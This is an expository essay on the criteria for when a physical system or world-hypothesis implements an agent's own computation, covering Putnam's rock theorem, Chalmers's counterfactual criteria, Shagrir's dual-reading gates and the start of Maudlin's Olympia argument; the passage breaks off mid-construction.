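# Formal criteria for when a physical hypothesis runs the agent's own computation

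## The question and the concepts it needs

Mathematicians define a computation abstractly, as a set of states and a rule that leads from one state to the next. Philosophers say that a physical object implements a computation, or runs it, when the object's physical states follow the computation's steps in the right way, as when a laptop runs a sorting program. Philosophers of mind have argued since the 1960s about what counts as the right way, because the claim that a brain is a kind of computer depends on the answer. Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealized decision-makers, later ran into the same problem for a different reason.

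The question arises for an agent that counts itself among the things in the world. Suppose the agent knows its own source code and has a complete description of one possible world. The world might be a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change colour in step, each according to the colours of its neighbours. A short text gives the rule and the starting colours, which determine the colour of every cell at every later moment. The agent's code does not appear in that text, but a patch of cells may still go through changes that amount to running it. There may be two such patches, or one that runs the code for a while and then breaks up. The agent needs a criterion to decide whether the world runs its code, and where. A criterion is a rule that takes a world and a program and returns a verdict.

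### What hangs on the verdict

An observation can count against a world only if the agent can tell what it would have observed there. *Naturalized Induction* (Oesterheld, 2017) gives a small example. An agent considers five equally likely worlds and then observes, say, that a lamp has come on. Two of the worlds contain no agents, and a third contains none that makes this observation. The remaining two each contain an agent that does, so the agent gives each of them probability 1/2 and rules out the others. The arithmetic is trivial once we know which worlds contain the agent, but Oesterheld's point is that nobody knows how to determine this in general.

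Whether a hypothesis runs the agent's computation also affects what the agent should do. In a case that Oesterheld calls One Button Per World, there are two possible worlds, each with one agent in a room with a button. The two agents resemble each other and want the same things. Pressing the button in world 1 creates one unit of value, and pressing it in world 2 destroys fifty. The agent knows that the occupant of world 1 runs its code. If the occupant of world 2 runs it too, the agent cannot tell which room it is in, and at even odds a press is worth ½ × 1 − ½ × 50 = −24.5. If the occupant of world 2 does not run the agent's code, the agent's own existence rules out world 2, and a press is worth +1. Causal decision theory, which considers only an act's effects, and evidential decision theory, which also considers what the act is evidence of, both recommend pressing only if the occupant of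 world 2 does not run the agent's code.

When both agents are in the same world, evidential and causal decision theory differ on when to refrain. An evidential agent refrains whatever the verdict, as long as its choice and the other's are strongly correlated. A causal agent refrains only if it might be the other agent. So some decision theories need a criterion more than others, though both of these need one to some extent.

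Ogren (2025), in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, describes agents whose rewards depend on which computations the universe runs, and to what extent. If a person's mind is a computation, such an agent can care about people it will never observe. But any vagueness in what counts as running a computation makes the agent's goals vague too.

### Outside the world and inside it

The question does not arise for AIXI, the best-known formal model of an ideal agent, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI sends actions to an environment, receives percepts back, and looks for the actions that earn the most reward. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons and has no reason to think that the game is simulating the player. AIXI's hypotheses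 are programs that output percepts, and it tests them by comparing their output with the percepts it has received.

AIXI weighs these hypotheses by the universal prior, which dates back to Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s. The prior treats each hypothesis as a program for one fixed universal computer and gives it a weight of about 2^-L, where L is the program's length in bits. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, motivates the formula with a counting argument. There are 2^N possible explanations N bits long, so any particular long one should get less weight than a short one. For example, a lamp that switches on or off every second produces the record 010101 and so on. If the program "alternate forever" takes 20 bits and "alternate for a million seconds, then stay off" takes 45, the longer program starts with 2^25, or about 33 million, times less weight.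 An agent learns by eliminating every program that contradicts the record. Both programs survive a thousand flips, so only the prior makes the agent expect the lamp to keep blinking.

A program can also describe a whole world, down to its cells or particles. Such a world program gets its weight in the same way, but it doesn't print percepts, so the agent has nothing to compare with its record. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the difference with two characters. Alexei plays a video game and knows which channel carries his observations. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to affect and is made of the same material as the rest of it. Her world is bigger than she is and may contain copies of her, so her inputs and outputs may have no single location. AIXI cannot represent even the simplest case of this, an environment that contains a second AIXI. It considers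 only environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that this environment is not one of them.

Soares asks what the right set of hypotheses for Emmy would be. It should presumably contain only world programs that "embed" her algorithm, since she would not exist in the others. But nobody has defined what it takes for one program to embed another.

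A designer could specify by hand how physical states correspond to the agent's experiences, for example with the rule that the agent is seeing blue when certain transistors carry a certain charge. Bensinger calls a belief of this kind a bridge hypothesis. *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* (Bensinger, 2014) objects to such rules partly on practical grounds, since a rule that fits one kind of brain may fail once its owner extends the visual cortex onto new hardware. The prior is also a problem, because the agent has to penalize complexity in both the physics and the bridge, and there is no obvious way to weigh one against the other.

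Ogren describes a worse consequence of building hypotheses around percepts. One possible hypothesis is that the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, will double as soon as every pixel in the agent's camera shows the same colour. If the agent's basic vocabulary is pixels, this takes only a few more bits to state than ordinary physics, so the universal prior gives it a fair amount of weight. Stated in terms of atoms, the same hypothesis requires a description of the camera, which makes it extremely long. A hand-written bridge rule brings the problem back, because it makes "what the agent sees" a short expression again.

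Bensinger nevertheless doubts that an agent can do without bridges, because the part that holds its beliefs and the part that changes them do different jobs. The agent would benefit from a general criterion that let it work out the bridge for any world it considers, given only its own code.

### Automata and mappings

The simplest machines on which to try out a criterion are finite-state automata. A finite-state automaton has finitely many states and a table that gives the next state for each present state and each input. A lamp with a push-button is one:

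| Present state | Press | No press |
|---|---|---|
| Off | On | Off |
| On | Off | On |

If we remove the button and let the lamp change on every tick of a clock, we get an automaton without inputs. Its whole table is "off goes to on, on goes to off", and its run from off is 0101 and so on. A run lists only the states that the machine visited, whereas the table also covers states that it never reached. Much of the later argument concerns how much of the table a physical system has to match.

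The agent's own program can be described in the same way if its memory is finite. With n bits of memory it has 2^n states, so even one kilobyte gives 2^8192 states, too many to write out in a table. We must still choose whether the criterion compares outputs or states. Merge sort and insertion sort return the same output for every list but take different steps, so they count as one computation if we compare only outputs and as two if we compare states. Oesterheld uses this example to argue that matching outputs are not enough to determine which processes share the agent's experiences.

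A mapping connects the table to a physical system. In a real lamp circuit, it might assign "off" to every physical state with a voltage below one volt and "on" to every state above two. Many physical states then correspond to each abstract state, and those from one to two volts correspond to none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* points out that something like this is unavoidable, because physics usually describes a continuum of states, while the abstract machine has only a list of discrete ones.

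A circuit whose output is high only when both inputs are high computes AND if high is read as 1, and OR if high is read as 0. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) makes the general point that changing the mapping from physical to computational states can change which computation a system carries out, even when its dynamics stay fixed. So the agent can't ask whether a world runs its code until someone specifies which mappings are allowed.

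### The simplest criterion

The most permissive answer is to allow all of them. Let the physical system pass through states p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, and let δ be the automaton's table, so that δ(s) is the state that follows s. The system runs the automaton over that period if there is some mapping f such that

f(pₜ₊₁) = δ(f(pₜ)) for every t from 1 to n − 1.

In words, the mapping translates the physical history into abstract states that follow the table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this "simple mapping account" to papers Hilary Putnam published in the 1960s. The account gets the easy cases right, since the blinking lamp satisfies it under the voltage mapping and a computer satisfies it for the programs it runs.

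The encyclopedia also gives a case that the account gets wrong. A rock in the morning sun warms from T to T+1, T+2 and then T+3. If we map T and T+2 to 0, and T+1 and T+3 to 1, the rock runs the blinking automaton, 0101. The same construction works for larger programs. Suppose a rock goes through a million physical states without repeating one. Pairing these in order with the first million states of the agent's program as the agent sees the lamp come on gives a mapping that satisfies the criterion. A second pairing makes the same rock, over the same period, an agent that sees the lamp stay dark.

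The triviality worry is that, under a given criterion, almost every physical system implements almost every computation. Putnam turned this into a theorem in 1988 to argue against computational theories of mind. Oesterheld treats it as uncontroversial that a world of nothing but rocks contains no agents, but under the simplest criterion such a world contains the agent in every condition it could be in. No observation then rules out any world with a rock in it, and the agent's beliefs about such worlds stay at their prior values. If the agent also values computations, it has no reason to prefer one such world to another, since all of them run every computation.

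A natural response is to tighten the permissive mapping. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) does this by requiring that the system would also have followed the table from states it never visited. Whether such requirements are enough is still disputed. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a recent result by Sutter and colleagues that amounts to an even stronger triviality argument than Putnam's.

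Oesterheld suspects that no criterion will work, because there seems to be no way to test whether a physical process implements an algorithm, and so perhaps no fact of the matter. Oesterheld instead explores an agent that skips the question and reasons as though a non-physical copy of itself existed in every possible world. It influences the real world only through its correlation with the things in it. But in One Button Per World such an agent never presses, even when world 2 obviously contains nothing that runs its code. It gives up a sure gain for the sake of a world that its own existence should have ruled out. That is a good reason to keep looking for a criterion, even for someone who shares Oesterheld's doubt.

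### What a criterion should do

Philosophers have drawn up requirements for accounts of physical computation. Shagrir's *Review of Physical Computation* sets out those of Gualtiero Piccinini, whose 2015 book defends a mechanistic account. They include objectivity (whether a system performs a computation is a matter of fact), "the right things compute" and "the wrong things don't compute". An agent looking for its own computation in a physical hypothesis can use these requirements, but it also needs others.

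1. **It should exclude rocks.** A rock should not run the agent's code, or should do so only to some negligible degree. This is the minimum if observations are to teach the agent anything. It is also less easy than it sounds: Kersten (2026), in *Neal G. Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini's The Physical Signature of Computation*, remarks that the intuitive line between a laptop and a bucket of water is harder to justify than one would expect.

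2. **It should include unfamiliar hardware.** Gears, relays and transistors can all carry out the same computation, and the agent may turn out to consist of something nobody has thought of. Soares adds that a theory of ideal learning should not take present-day physics for granted, so the criterion cannot mention voltages, or even particles. How far this should go is unclear. On Ogren's account, 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid are already enough for the universe to have computed 7 × 9, and a criterion that generous has to explain why it stops short of the rock.

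3. **It should handle partial and multiple instances.** A computer may lose power halfway through the program, or run it correctly on all but a few inputs. A large world may run the code twice. Demski and Garrabrant ask whether an agent with a copy elsewhere should act as though it were steering both, and Oesterheld leaves open whether a world with more copies in it thereby becomes more probable. A bare yes or no is too little to settle either matter.

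4. **The agent itself should be able to use it.** The agent has its own code and a world program, and the criterion should need nothing else. An appeal to what an engineer intended, or to which mappings strike an observer as natural, is no help unless somebody can define those things for a grid of coloured cells. Piccinini's mechanistic account faces this difficulty. It excludes rocks because their parts have no functions to perform, so the agent would first need a formal test for having a function.

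Part of the last requirement is harder to meet because the agent is smaller than its world. Soares gives the example of an agent that considers only programs below a certain length that take at most t steps between observations. The agent must itself take more than t steps to consider them all, and so must any world that contains it. It therefore gives probability zero to every world in which it exists. To deal with this, Demski and Garrabrant suggest that an agent might know the exact laws and starting conditions of its world, which can have a short description, and work out their consequences only roughly. In practice, such an agent can't use a criterion that requires a full simulation of the world. That criterion might still be the right definition, just as AIXI has taught people a good deal about learning even though no computer can run it.

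## A rock: Putnam's theorem and Chalmers's causal criterion

The warming rock runs the blinking automaton because it passes through four different temperatures. Hilary Putnam showed that the result does not depend on temperature. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), he proved that every ordinary open system implements every finite-state automaton that has no inputs. An open system is one that its surroundings can affect, which covers nearly everything. According to Shagrir's *Computation, implementation, cognition*, Ian Hinckfuss had already pointed out in the 1970s that a bucket of water in the sun has the functional organization of a human being if we group its states suitably.

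### The proof

Chalmers reproduces Putnam's example of a two-state automaton whose table is "A goes to B, B goes to A". Starting from A, it runs through A, B, A, B, A, B, A. The task is to show that a rock runs this automaton between 12:00 and 12:07.

1. Describe the rock at each instant by its maximal state, which specifies its physical condition in perfect detail. Putnam assumes that no ordinary system is in the same maximal state at two different times, because electromagnetic and gravitational signals from some natural clock always reach it. Putnam calls this the Principle of Noncyclical Behavior.
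2. Cut the seven minutes into one-minute intervals. Let r₁ be the set of all maximal states the rock passes through from 12:00 up to 12:01, r₂ the set for the next minute, and so on up to r₇. By the principle, no maximal state belongs to two of these sets.
3. Pool the odd minutes into one physical state, a = r₁ ∪ r₃ ∪ r₅ ∪ r₇, and the even minutes into another, b = r₂ ∪ r₄ ∪ r₆. Philosophers call a and b disjunctions, since the rock is in a just when it is in r₁ or r₃ or r₅ or r₇.
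4. Map a to A and b to B. Over the seven minutes the rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, and the mapping turns this into the automaton's run.

To implement a different automaton, we only need to pool the regions differently. For one that cycles through X, Y and Z, we map r₁ ∪ r₄ ∪ r₇ to X, r₂ ∪ r₅ to Y and r₃ ∪ r₆ to Z. To fit a longer run into the same period, we divide the period into shorter intervals.

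Step 2 relies on the noncyclical principle. If the rock returned at 12:05:30 to exactly the condition it was in at 12:02:30, that condition would belong to both r₃ and r₆, so the mapping would label it both a and b. Chalmers accepts the principle for the sake of argument, though signals from several sources might cancel out and let a system repeat itself. The principle can fail in a cellular automaton, since a block of cells that never changes has only one maximal state. But the construction still works for any patch that goes through enough different patterns.

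Putnam also wanted the rock's being in a to cause its being in b. He imagined a mathematically omniscient being who knows that the rock is in a at some moment and what the conditions at its boundary are. Using a second principle, that physical change is continuous, this being can work out the rock's exact maximal state. Given the later boundary conditions and the laws of nature, it can then work out that the rock will be in b during the next minute.

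Ordinary physical states also group different conditions together, so the pooled states can't be dismissed just because they look like arbitrary collections of unrelated conditions, as many readers first object. Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, gives the example of a rock's thermal energy, which countless different arrangements of its particles share. In an ordinary computer, too, many different signals in different components can make up one computational state. Chalmers does not press the objection, because nobody has an objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that would support it.

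### Searle's wall

John Searle, a philosopher who denied that running a program could be enough for having a mind, made a similar claim less formally. In a passage quoted in *Do Walls Compute After All?* (Scheutz, 1998), he says that the wall behind his back is running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. A typical wall contains more than 10²⁵ atoms, all in motion, so Searle thinks such a pattern almost certainly exists.

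Searle never shows the pattern in the wall that he says implements WordStar, and Sprevak allows that a sceptic could reasonably ask to see it. Putnam's construction provides part of it. The theorem covers only automata without inputs, and WordStar takes keystrokes. But if we fix in advance what the user types, WordStar becomes an automaton without inputs, and the construction gives a pattern in the wall for that one typing session.

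Searle concludes that the physics of an object does not determine which program it runs. In his view, an object runs a program only relative to the symbols that people assign to its physical states. Sprevak notes that explaining minds as computations would then be circular, because the explanation would already rely on the minds that assign the symbols. An agent looking for itself in the description of a world would face the same circularity. It would need an observer to say which patches of cells run its code, but whether the world contains any observers is part of what it is trying to find out.

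### Lawful transitions

Chalmers thinks Putnam's rock does not satisfy the table in the sense needed for implementation. In Putnam's construction, "if the rock is in a, it goes to b" describes only what happened between 12:00 and 12:07. Implementation requires that if the rock were in a, however it got there, it would go to b. Chalmers calls this a strong conditional, and the rock violates it in two ways.

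One problem with Putnam's construction is that the rock's state transitions are unreliable. Had one extra photon struck the rock at noon, or had the rock been a trillionth of a degree warmer, it might have passed through maximal states outside the sets r₁ to r₇, and the mapping does not cover those states. Putnam's appeal to an omniscient being that can predict the transitions does not help, because he tells it the boundary conditions during the minute it has to predict. Chalmers remarks that this is no more interesting than saying that if we fix the rock's state in the next minute, its state in the next minute is fixed.

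The rock also has nothing corresponding to the unused part of the table. Suppose we add two states, C and D, to the automaton, with "C goes to D" and "D goes to A". A run that starts from A never reaches them, and Putnam's mapping assigns no physical states to them, so the rock reproduces only that one run.

So Chalmers revises the criterion. A physical system runs an inputless automaton during a period if there is a mapping f from its physical states onto all the states of the automaton such that, for every transition P → Q in the table:

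if the system is in a physical state p with f(p) = P, this causes it to go to a state q with f(q) = Q.

This is the counterfactual criterion in its simplest form. Putnam had anticipated something like it and objected that counterfactuals depend on a vague notion of similarity between possible worlds. The objection applies to claims such as "if the rock had not been in a, it would not have gone to b", but Chalmers needs only the claim that a leads to b in all, or perhaps most, circumstances. The law of gravity is a claim of the same kind about any two masses, and it is not too vague to use. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, bases a rejoinder on the weaker claim that every open system at least reproduces a single run over a finite time.

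### A clock and a dial

The revised criterion excludes Putnam's construction, but Chalmers shows that it does not exclude the rock. Suppose the rock contains a clock and a dial. The clock is a part that reliably goes through a sequence of distinct states whatever happens around it, and the dial is a part that stays in whichever of several states it is put. A decaying radioactive trace might serve as the clock and a scratch on the surface as the dial. If [i, j] is the state in which the clock is at i and the dial at j, the laws of nature take [i, j] to [i + 1, j].

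The mapping for the four-state automaton A → B, B → A, C → D, D → A looks like this:

| Clock | Dial at 1 | Dial at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C |
| 2 | B | D |
| 3 | A | A |
| 4 | B | B |
| 5 | A | A |

The dial is actually at 1, and the rock goes through A, B, A, B, A. If the dial had been at 2 when the clock started, the rock would have started in C and then gone to D. Each physical state in the table goes to a state with the right label, so every strong conditional holds, including those for states the rock never enters. A larger automaton may need more dial positions, one for each stretch of its table that the earlier columns have not covered. The only remaining problem is that the clock's last state has no successor. Chalmers solves it by assuming a clock that never runs out, which seems plausible for most continuous systems.

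Every system with a clock and a dial implements every inputless automaton, and Sprevak points out that adding a wristwatch is enough for a system that lacks them. Chalmers had earlier relied on counterfactuals to block the triviality worry altogether.

The construction works because inputless automata have little structure. Without inputs, each state has exactly one successor, so the table consists of chains of states that may merge and that end in loops. A clock can follow any chain, and a dial can select the chain. Chalmers concludes that inputless automata are the wrong way to describe a mind. A film of someone's life goes through the right sequence of images, but it could not have gone differently, whereas the person would have acted differently if something different had happened.

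For the same reason, the agent has to describe its code as something that would have responded to other observations too. If it describes the code together with one fixed series of observations, it has described an inputless automaton, and a rock with a clock and a dial runs that automaton.

### Inputs and outputs

An automaton with inputs and outputs has a table with entries of the form (I, S) → (S′, O), meaning that if it receives input I in state S, it goes to state S′ and produces output O. The criterion now requires a mapping for inputs and outputs as well as for states, and the physical system must follow the table for every pair of input and state.

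A clock can no longer satisfy the criterion. When the push-button lamp is Off, pressing the button should switch the lamp to On, and not pressing it should leave the lamp Off. A clock whose state 1 stands for Off goes to state 2 either way, so state 2 would have to stand for both On and Off.

Unlike the clock, a notepad can run the lamp automaton. Suppose a system records at every tick whether someone pressed the button. If we map every page with an even number of presses to Off and every page with an odd number to On, then a press in an Off state makes the count odd, and the new state is On. The mapping gives the correct next state for every page and every input, so the notepad runs the lamp automaton, although nothing in it switches anything on or off. Chalmers calls such a record an input memory and proves that any system with an input memory and a dial implements every automaton whose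 outputs depend on inputs in the same way as the system's own.

Chalmers also gives an example with a result that is hard to accept. One automaton outputs zero whatever it receives. Another takes a number, tests exhaustively whether it is prime, and then outputs zero in either case. Any device that implements the first automaton and has a notepad and a dial also implements the second, because the mapping labels each page with the stage that the prime test would have reached. Likewise, two people with the same behavioural dispositions would run the same automata if each carried a video camera and a dial in a pocket. Putnam had already used a simpler construction to argue that a theory identifying minds by their internal organization reduces to one based only on behaviour. In *Online Papers*, Godfrey-Smith describes a 2009 paper that surveys and extends arguments of this kind. The general conclusion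 of these arguments is that a functional description either applies trivially to any complex system or only describes behaviour. According to Sprevak, Godfrey-Smith reaches the second outcome under conditions even easier to meet than having a notepad and a dial.

A rock does not seem to behave like a word processor or an agent, but whether this excludes it depends on what counts as an input or output. Sprevak distinguishes two readings. On the weak reading, any physical events can serve as inputs and outputs as long as some mapping makes them fit. The thin outer layer of a rock is itself an open system, so Putnam's method can label its states as keystrokes and printed letters, and requiring the right inputs and outputs changes very little. On the strong reading, inputs and outputs must be of a particular physical kind, such as real keystrokes, so the wall is certainly not running WordStar.

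Shagrir observes that on the strong reading, which defines inputs and outputs by their physics, a robot with metal arms can never run the same computation as a human with arms of flesh. The problem is worse for an agent that may consist of unfamiliar hardware or coloured cells, because no list of approved inputs would apply.

### Automata with parts

Chalmers puts the blame on the automata again. A state of a finite-state automaton is a single label with nothing inside it, whereas a computer or a brain consists of many parts that affect one another. So Chalmers introduces the combinatorial-state automaton, whose state is a list

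S = [S¹, S², …, Sⁿ]

in which each component Sʲ can take finitely many values. Inputs and outputs can be lists too. The table gives a separate rule for each component,

S′ʲ = δⱼ(S, I),

so the next value of each part can depend on all the parts and on the input, though often it depends on just a few neighbours. Turing machines with a finite tape and finite cellular automata both fit this description.

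A physical system implements such an automaton if we can divide the system into n parts and map each part's physical states onto the values of the corresponding component, so that every transition in the table holds as a strong conditional. Chalmers adds that each component must correspond to a distinct physical region.

An automaton with two components, x and y, shows the difference. At each step, the new x is 1 if exactly one of x and y is 1, and otherwise 0. The new y is the old x. Starting from [1, 0], it goes to [1, 1], then [0, 1], then back to [1, 0]. Now divide a rock into two halves, each with its own clock, and label the clock states to match:

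| Minute | Left half | x | Right half | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p₁ | 1 | q₁ | 0 |
| 2 | p₂ | 1 | q₂ | 1 |
| 3 | p₃ | 0 | q₃ | 1 |
| 4 | p₄ | 1 | q₄ | 0 |

The actual run matches the computation perfectly. But suppose the right half's clock had been a minute fast, so that the left half was in p₁ while the right half was in q₂. These states mean x = 1 and y = 1, so the next x should be 0. The left half still goes to p₂, which means x = 1. No relabelling helps, because the next x has to depend on y and the right half doesn't affect the left half. A single dictionary for the whole rock could have given the combination of p₁ and q₂ its own label. But with a separate dictionary for each half, the labels of p₁ and q₂ also fix the label of their combination.

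Counting shows roughly how strong the requirement is. Suppose a system has three regions with two physical states each. There are 48 ways to map it onto three two-valued components, with 6 ways to match regions to components and 8 ways to choose the labels. But there are 8⁸, or about 17 million, different tables for such an automaton, so the system runs at most 48 of them. Real regions have vastly more states, which allows many more mappings, and Putnam's argument relied on that freedom. But each added mapping must still give the right result for every combination of component states.

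Chalmers looked for a trivial system that would still meet his criterion. Giving each part a record of its own inputs fails for the same reason as the two clocks, because the record contains nothing about the other parts. Every part would have to record the complete state of every part, including their records. With three parts, the records would triple in length at each step. After 100 steps they would be 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, times longer, and the system would be larger than the known universe. An automaton complex enough to describe a brain would have far more than three parts, so a trivial system built to match it would reach that size within a fraction of a second of the brain's activity.

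Chalmers thinks this ends the triviality worry for physically possible systems. But the exploding system still satisfies the criterion, and he thinks it should not. He considers requiring that a single uniform mechanism underlie each transition, or that the records play some causal role in the system's behaviour, but he does not see how to spell out either idea and leaves the matter open.

The gap is wider for the agent than for a philosopher of mind, because the agent's hypotheses are programs, which need not respect our universe's size or laws. A program that makes every part of a world copy every other part at each step is only a few lines long, so the universal prior gives it a good deal of weight. If the world also had some dials, the agent would find every automaton with the same number of parts running there.

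### How separate must the parts be?

The new criterion is stronger than the old one mainly because it requires distinct regions. Sprevak shows this by turning any combinatorial-state automaton into an ordinary one. He numbers the values of each component and uses them as exponents of prime numbers, so that the list [S¹, S², S³] becomes the single number 2^S¹ × 3^S² × 5^S³, and [1, 0, 2] becomes 50. Factorizing the number recovers the list, so the two automata have the same states and transitions and differ only in notation. Chalmers agrees that without a condition on the parts the new criterion collapses into the old one. If a mapping may read each component off the state of the whole rock, "x is 1" can be a set of states of the whole rock, and the clock and dial are again enough to satisfy the criterion.

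Requiring separate regions is not quite right, because some real devices break the rule. Sprevak gives several examples. Radio signals at different frequencies share the same space, and mercury delay lines, an early form of computer memory, stored data as pulses that travelled one after another through the same tube. Modern computers move data between physical locations during a computation and track it with pointers. For this last case, Chalmers suggests a two-stage definition. The computer must meet the usual condition for running a larger automaton that includes the pointers, and a purely mathematical relation must then connect that automaton to the intended one.

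Sprevak also argues that requiring separate regions is not enough to exclude rocks. Any n touching regions of a rock are open systems, so by Putnam's theorem each implements any automaton we like. If we treat whatever happens at their shared borders as the signals they exchange, and label these signals as the mapping requires, the rock as a whole goes through the transitions of the combinatorial-state automaton. Sprevak writes that it is not hard to strengthen the result so that the transitions also hold counterfactually, but gives no construction. This looks like the difficult step. The two clocks failed because neither half would have reacted if the other had been different, and labelling the borders does not make the regions react to each other. The obvious remedy is to have each region record the states of the others, which leads back to Chalmers's exploding system. Sprevak's argument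 does defeat a version of the criterion that covers only what actually happens.

Scheutz objects more generally that any account that only matches physical states with abstract ones will fail, because someone who chooses the physical states cleverly can always find a match. Scheutz thinks replies like Chalmers's do not address this underlying problem. Scheutz's 1998 paper mainly criticizes the philosopher Jack Copeland's proposal that a labelling is honest only if it supports counterfactuals and was not made after the event by copying the record of a real computer. To show that a wall can run any finite-state automaton, Scheutz treats the wall's surface as its input and the interior as its state, then uses the automaton's table to label the interior interval by interval. Scheutz argues that this labelling meets both of Copeland's conditions. However, the construction relies on weak inputs.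 Chalmers says that the mapping of inputs needs further restrictions but does not specify them.

In later work, which Shagrir describes, Scheutz attributes the problem to the free grouping of physical states. The physicist Christopher Moore had shown in 1990 how to embed a universal Turing machine in a single particle bouncing between mirrors, with the tape encoded in the binary digits of the particle's position. Scheutz proposes starting from a fixed physical theory, such as circuit theory, that already sorts physical states into types. Relative to those types, each system has one characteristic automaton that captures its whole causal structure, and the system implements exactly the automata that are no more complex than that one. A rock then runs only very simple automata relative to a theory of large objects, though it might still run complicated ones relative to quantum mechanics.

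Shagrir points out that a computer scientist can pick the theory that serves a purpose, while someone who wants to explain minds by computation cannot appeal to purposes. The agent has the same problem, but the vocabulary of its world program, such as cells and colours, gives it some guidance. However, a program in a quite different vocabulary may produce the same world. According to Shagrir, Godfrey-Smith proposes that the components must map to independent parts of the system and that the states grouped under one label must be physically similar. This excludes Putnam's heaps if we can define similarity for an arbitrary world program. Other proposals limit how complex the mapping may be.

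### One machine, several automata

Even a strict criterion may find more than one automaton in the same machine. Shagrir constructs examples from electronic gates whose voltages fall into three bands: low (below 2.5 volts), middle (2.5 to 5) and high (above 5). Two of them, P and S, behave as follows:

| Inputs | Output of P | Output of S |
|---|---|---|
| Low, low | Low | Low |
| Low, middle | Middle | Low |
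| Low, high | Middle | Low |
| Middle, middle | Middle | Middle |
| Middle, high | Middle | Middle |
| High, high | High | High |

P is an AND gate if only high voltages count as 1, and an OR gate if middle voltages do too. S is an AND gate on both readings. A chain of gates S, P, S, P therefore computes four ANDs on the first reading and AND, OR, AND, OR on the second. The two automata have the same number of gates, both readings divide the machine into the same separate parts, and every transition is lawful, so Chalmers's criterion gives no reason to prefer one automaton over the other.

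A single event in gate S can belong to two instances of the same automaton that are in different states. When both inputs are 3 volts, the output is about 3 volts. Under one reading, this is 0 and 0 giving 0, and under the other it is 1 and 1 giving 1. Shagrir infers that a single brain-like machine could run two copies of one mind, one seeing a red ball and the other a blue one.

This last inference needs more than three bands. With three, any voltage that counts as 1 on the stricter reading also counts as 1 on the looser one, so a gate can't be NOT on both. A middle voltage reads as 0 on the stricter reading and 1 on the looser, so the output would have to read as 1 on the stricter and 0 on the looser, and no voltage does. Shagrir's third example, a gate that is supposed to be XOR on one reading and NAND on the other, fails for a similar reason. Given 3 volts on both inputs, it puts out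 a middle voltage, so on the looser reading inputs of 1 and 1 give 1, whereas NAND requires 0. With four bands, one for each pair of bits, a gate can carry out any two operations at once. One of the two readings must then give the same label, 0 or 1, to two bands that are not adjacent, so it needs a small disjunction after all. A requirement that grouped states be physically similar might exclude that reading, but Chalmers's criterion does not.

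Shagrir considers other ways to exclude the second automaton. One is to count only the most complex automaton that a system runs, but then a person would not have a mind if some of their neurons turned out to have three stable states instead of two. Another is to look at the machine's surroundings. If its output moves an arm only above 2.5 volts, the looser reading seems right. But if the arm moves a little at middle voltages and a lot at high ones, both readings fit the arm too.

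Chalmers had already accepted this consequence in 1996. A computer can run two programs at once, and every system implements the trivial one-state automaton, so we should not expect a single answer to what a machine computes. Which automata it implements is still an objective matter, so Searle's conclusion does not follow. The triviality worry would return only if every system implemented every automaton. If minds arise from computations, Chalmers suggests ascribing each mind to a pair of a system and an automaton, so that one system can have two minds.

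Shagrir does not think this can be dismissed. A companion paper, *Can a Brain Possess Two Minds?* (2012), argues that it raises many epistemological problems and undermines the assumption that the mental depends on the physical. The additional mind would have false beliefs about its surroundings and no influence of its own on what the body does.

An agent can accept Chalmers's answer more easily than a philosopher of mind can. Someone could build a machine from four-band gates that runs the agent's code twice, once with the lamp lit and once with it dark, and the agent could not rule out that world by looking at the lamp. But four-band gates do not form in rocks by accident, so the agent can still learn from the lamp about most other worlds.

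## A machine that replays a recording: do unused states matter?

Chalmers's criterion excludes most rocks because it depends on what they would have done in states they never entered. The same requirement has an odd consequence for machines that look much more like computers. Suppose a computer runs the push-button lamp automaton for three ticks, starting from Off, while a punched card records its states. A second device then reads the card and steps through the recorded states, and someone presses its button at the same ticks as before.

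| Tick | Button | Computer | Replay device |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pressed | On | On |
| 2 | Not pressed | On | On |
| 3 | Pressed | Off | Off |

The computer and the replay device match on everything that happened, and they would still match if the card recorded every bit of the computer's memory. They differ in what would have happened otherwise. If nobody had pressed the button at tick 3, the computer would have stayed On, but the replay device would have gone to Off because the card records Off. If a stray particle had flipped one bit of memory, the computer's bits that depend on it would have changed at the next step, but the replay device would still have taken its next bits from the card.

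Chalmers's criterion therefore implies that the computer runs the automaton and the replay device does not, because of transitions that neither machine made. Two philosophers have argued that such transitions cannot affect whether a machine has experiences.

### Olympia

Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, argues against the theory that a system is conscious because of the program it runs. To do so, he looks for the machine that can run a given program with the least physical activity. As he understands the theory, any machine running a certain program on a certain input has, say, a toothache, and nothing has a toothache without performing some nontrivial computation. He adds a third claim, the supervenience thesis, that what a system experiences during a period depends only on its physical activity in that period. An inert object that never interacts with the system therefore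 makes no difference to its experience.

The program is for a Turing machine, which moves a head along a tape, reading and writing symbols, and follows a table that gives its next action for each state and symbol. Maudlin rules out trivial changes of state, such as a rock lying on a table first from 12:00 to 12:01 and then from 12:01 to 12:02. He then builds his machine in four steps.

1. Start with any machine that runs the program. Maudlin calls it Klara and imagines it as clockwork, perhaps as large as the solar system. Its tape is a row of water troughs, in which full means 1 and empty means 0.
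2. Note the order in which Klara visits the troughs on one particular run, and rearrange them so that this run goes from left to right. Klara gets a map of the new arrangement. If the run returns to a trough, put a second trough at the later position and join the two with a pipe, so that they fill and empty together.
3. Replace Klara with an arm that travels along the row. Where Klara emptied a trough, the arm hits a rod that opens the drain, and where Klara filled one, a hose on the arm fills it.
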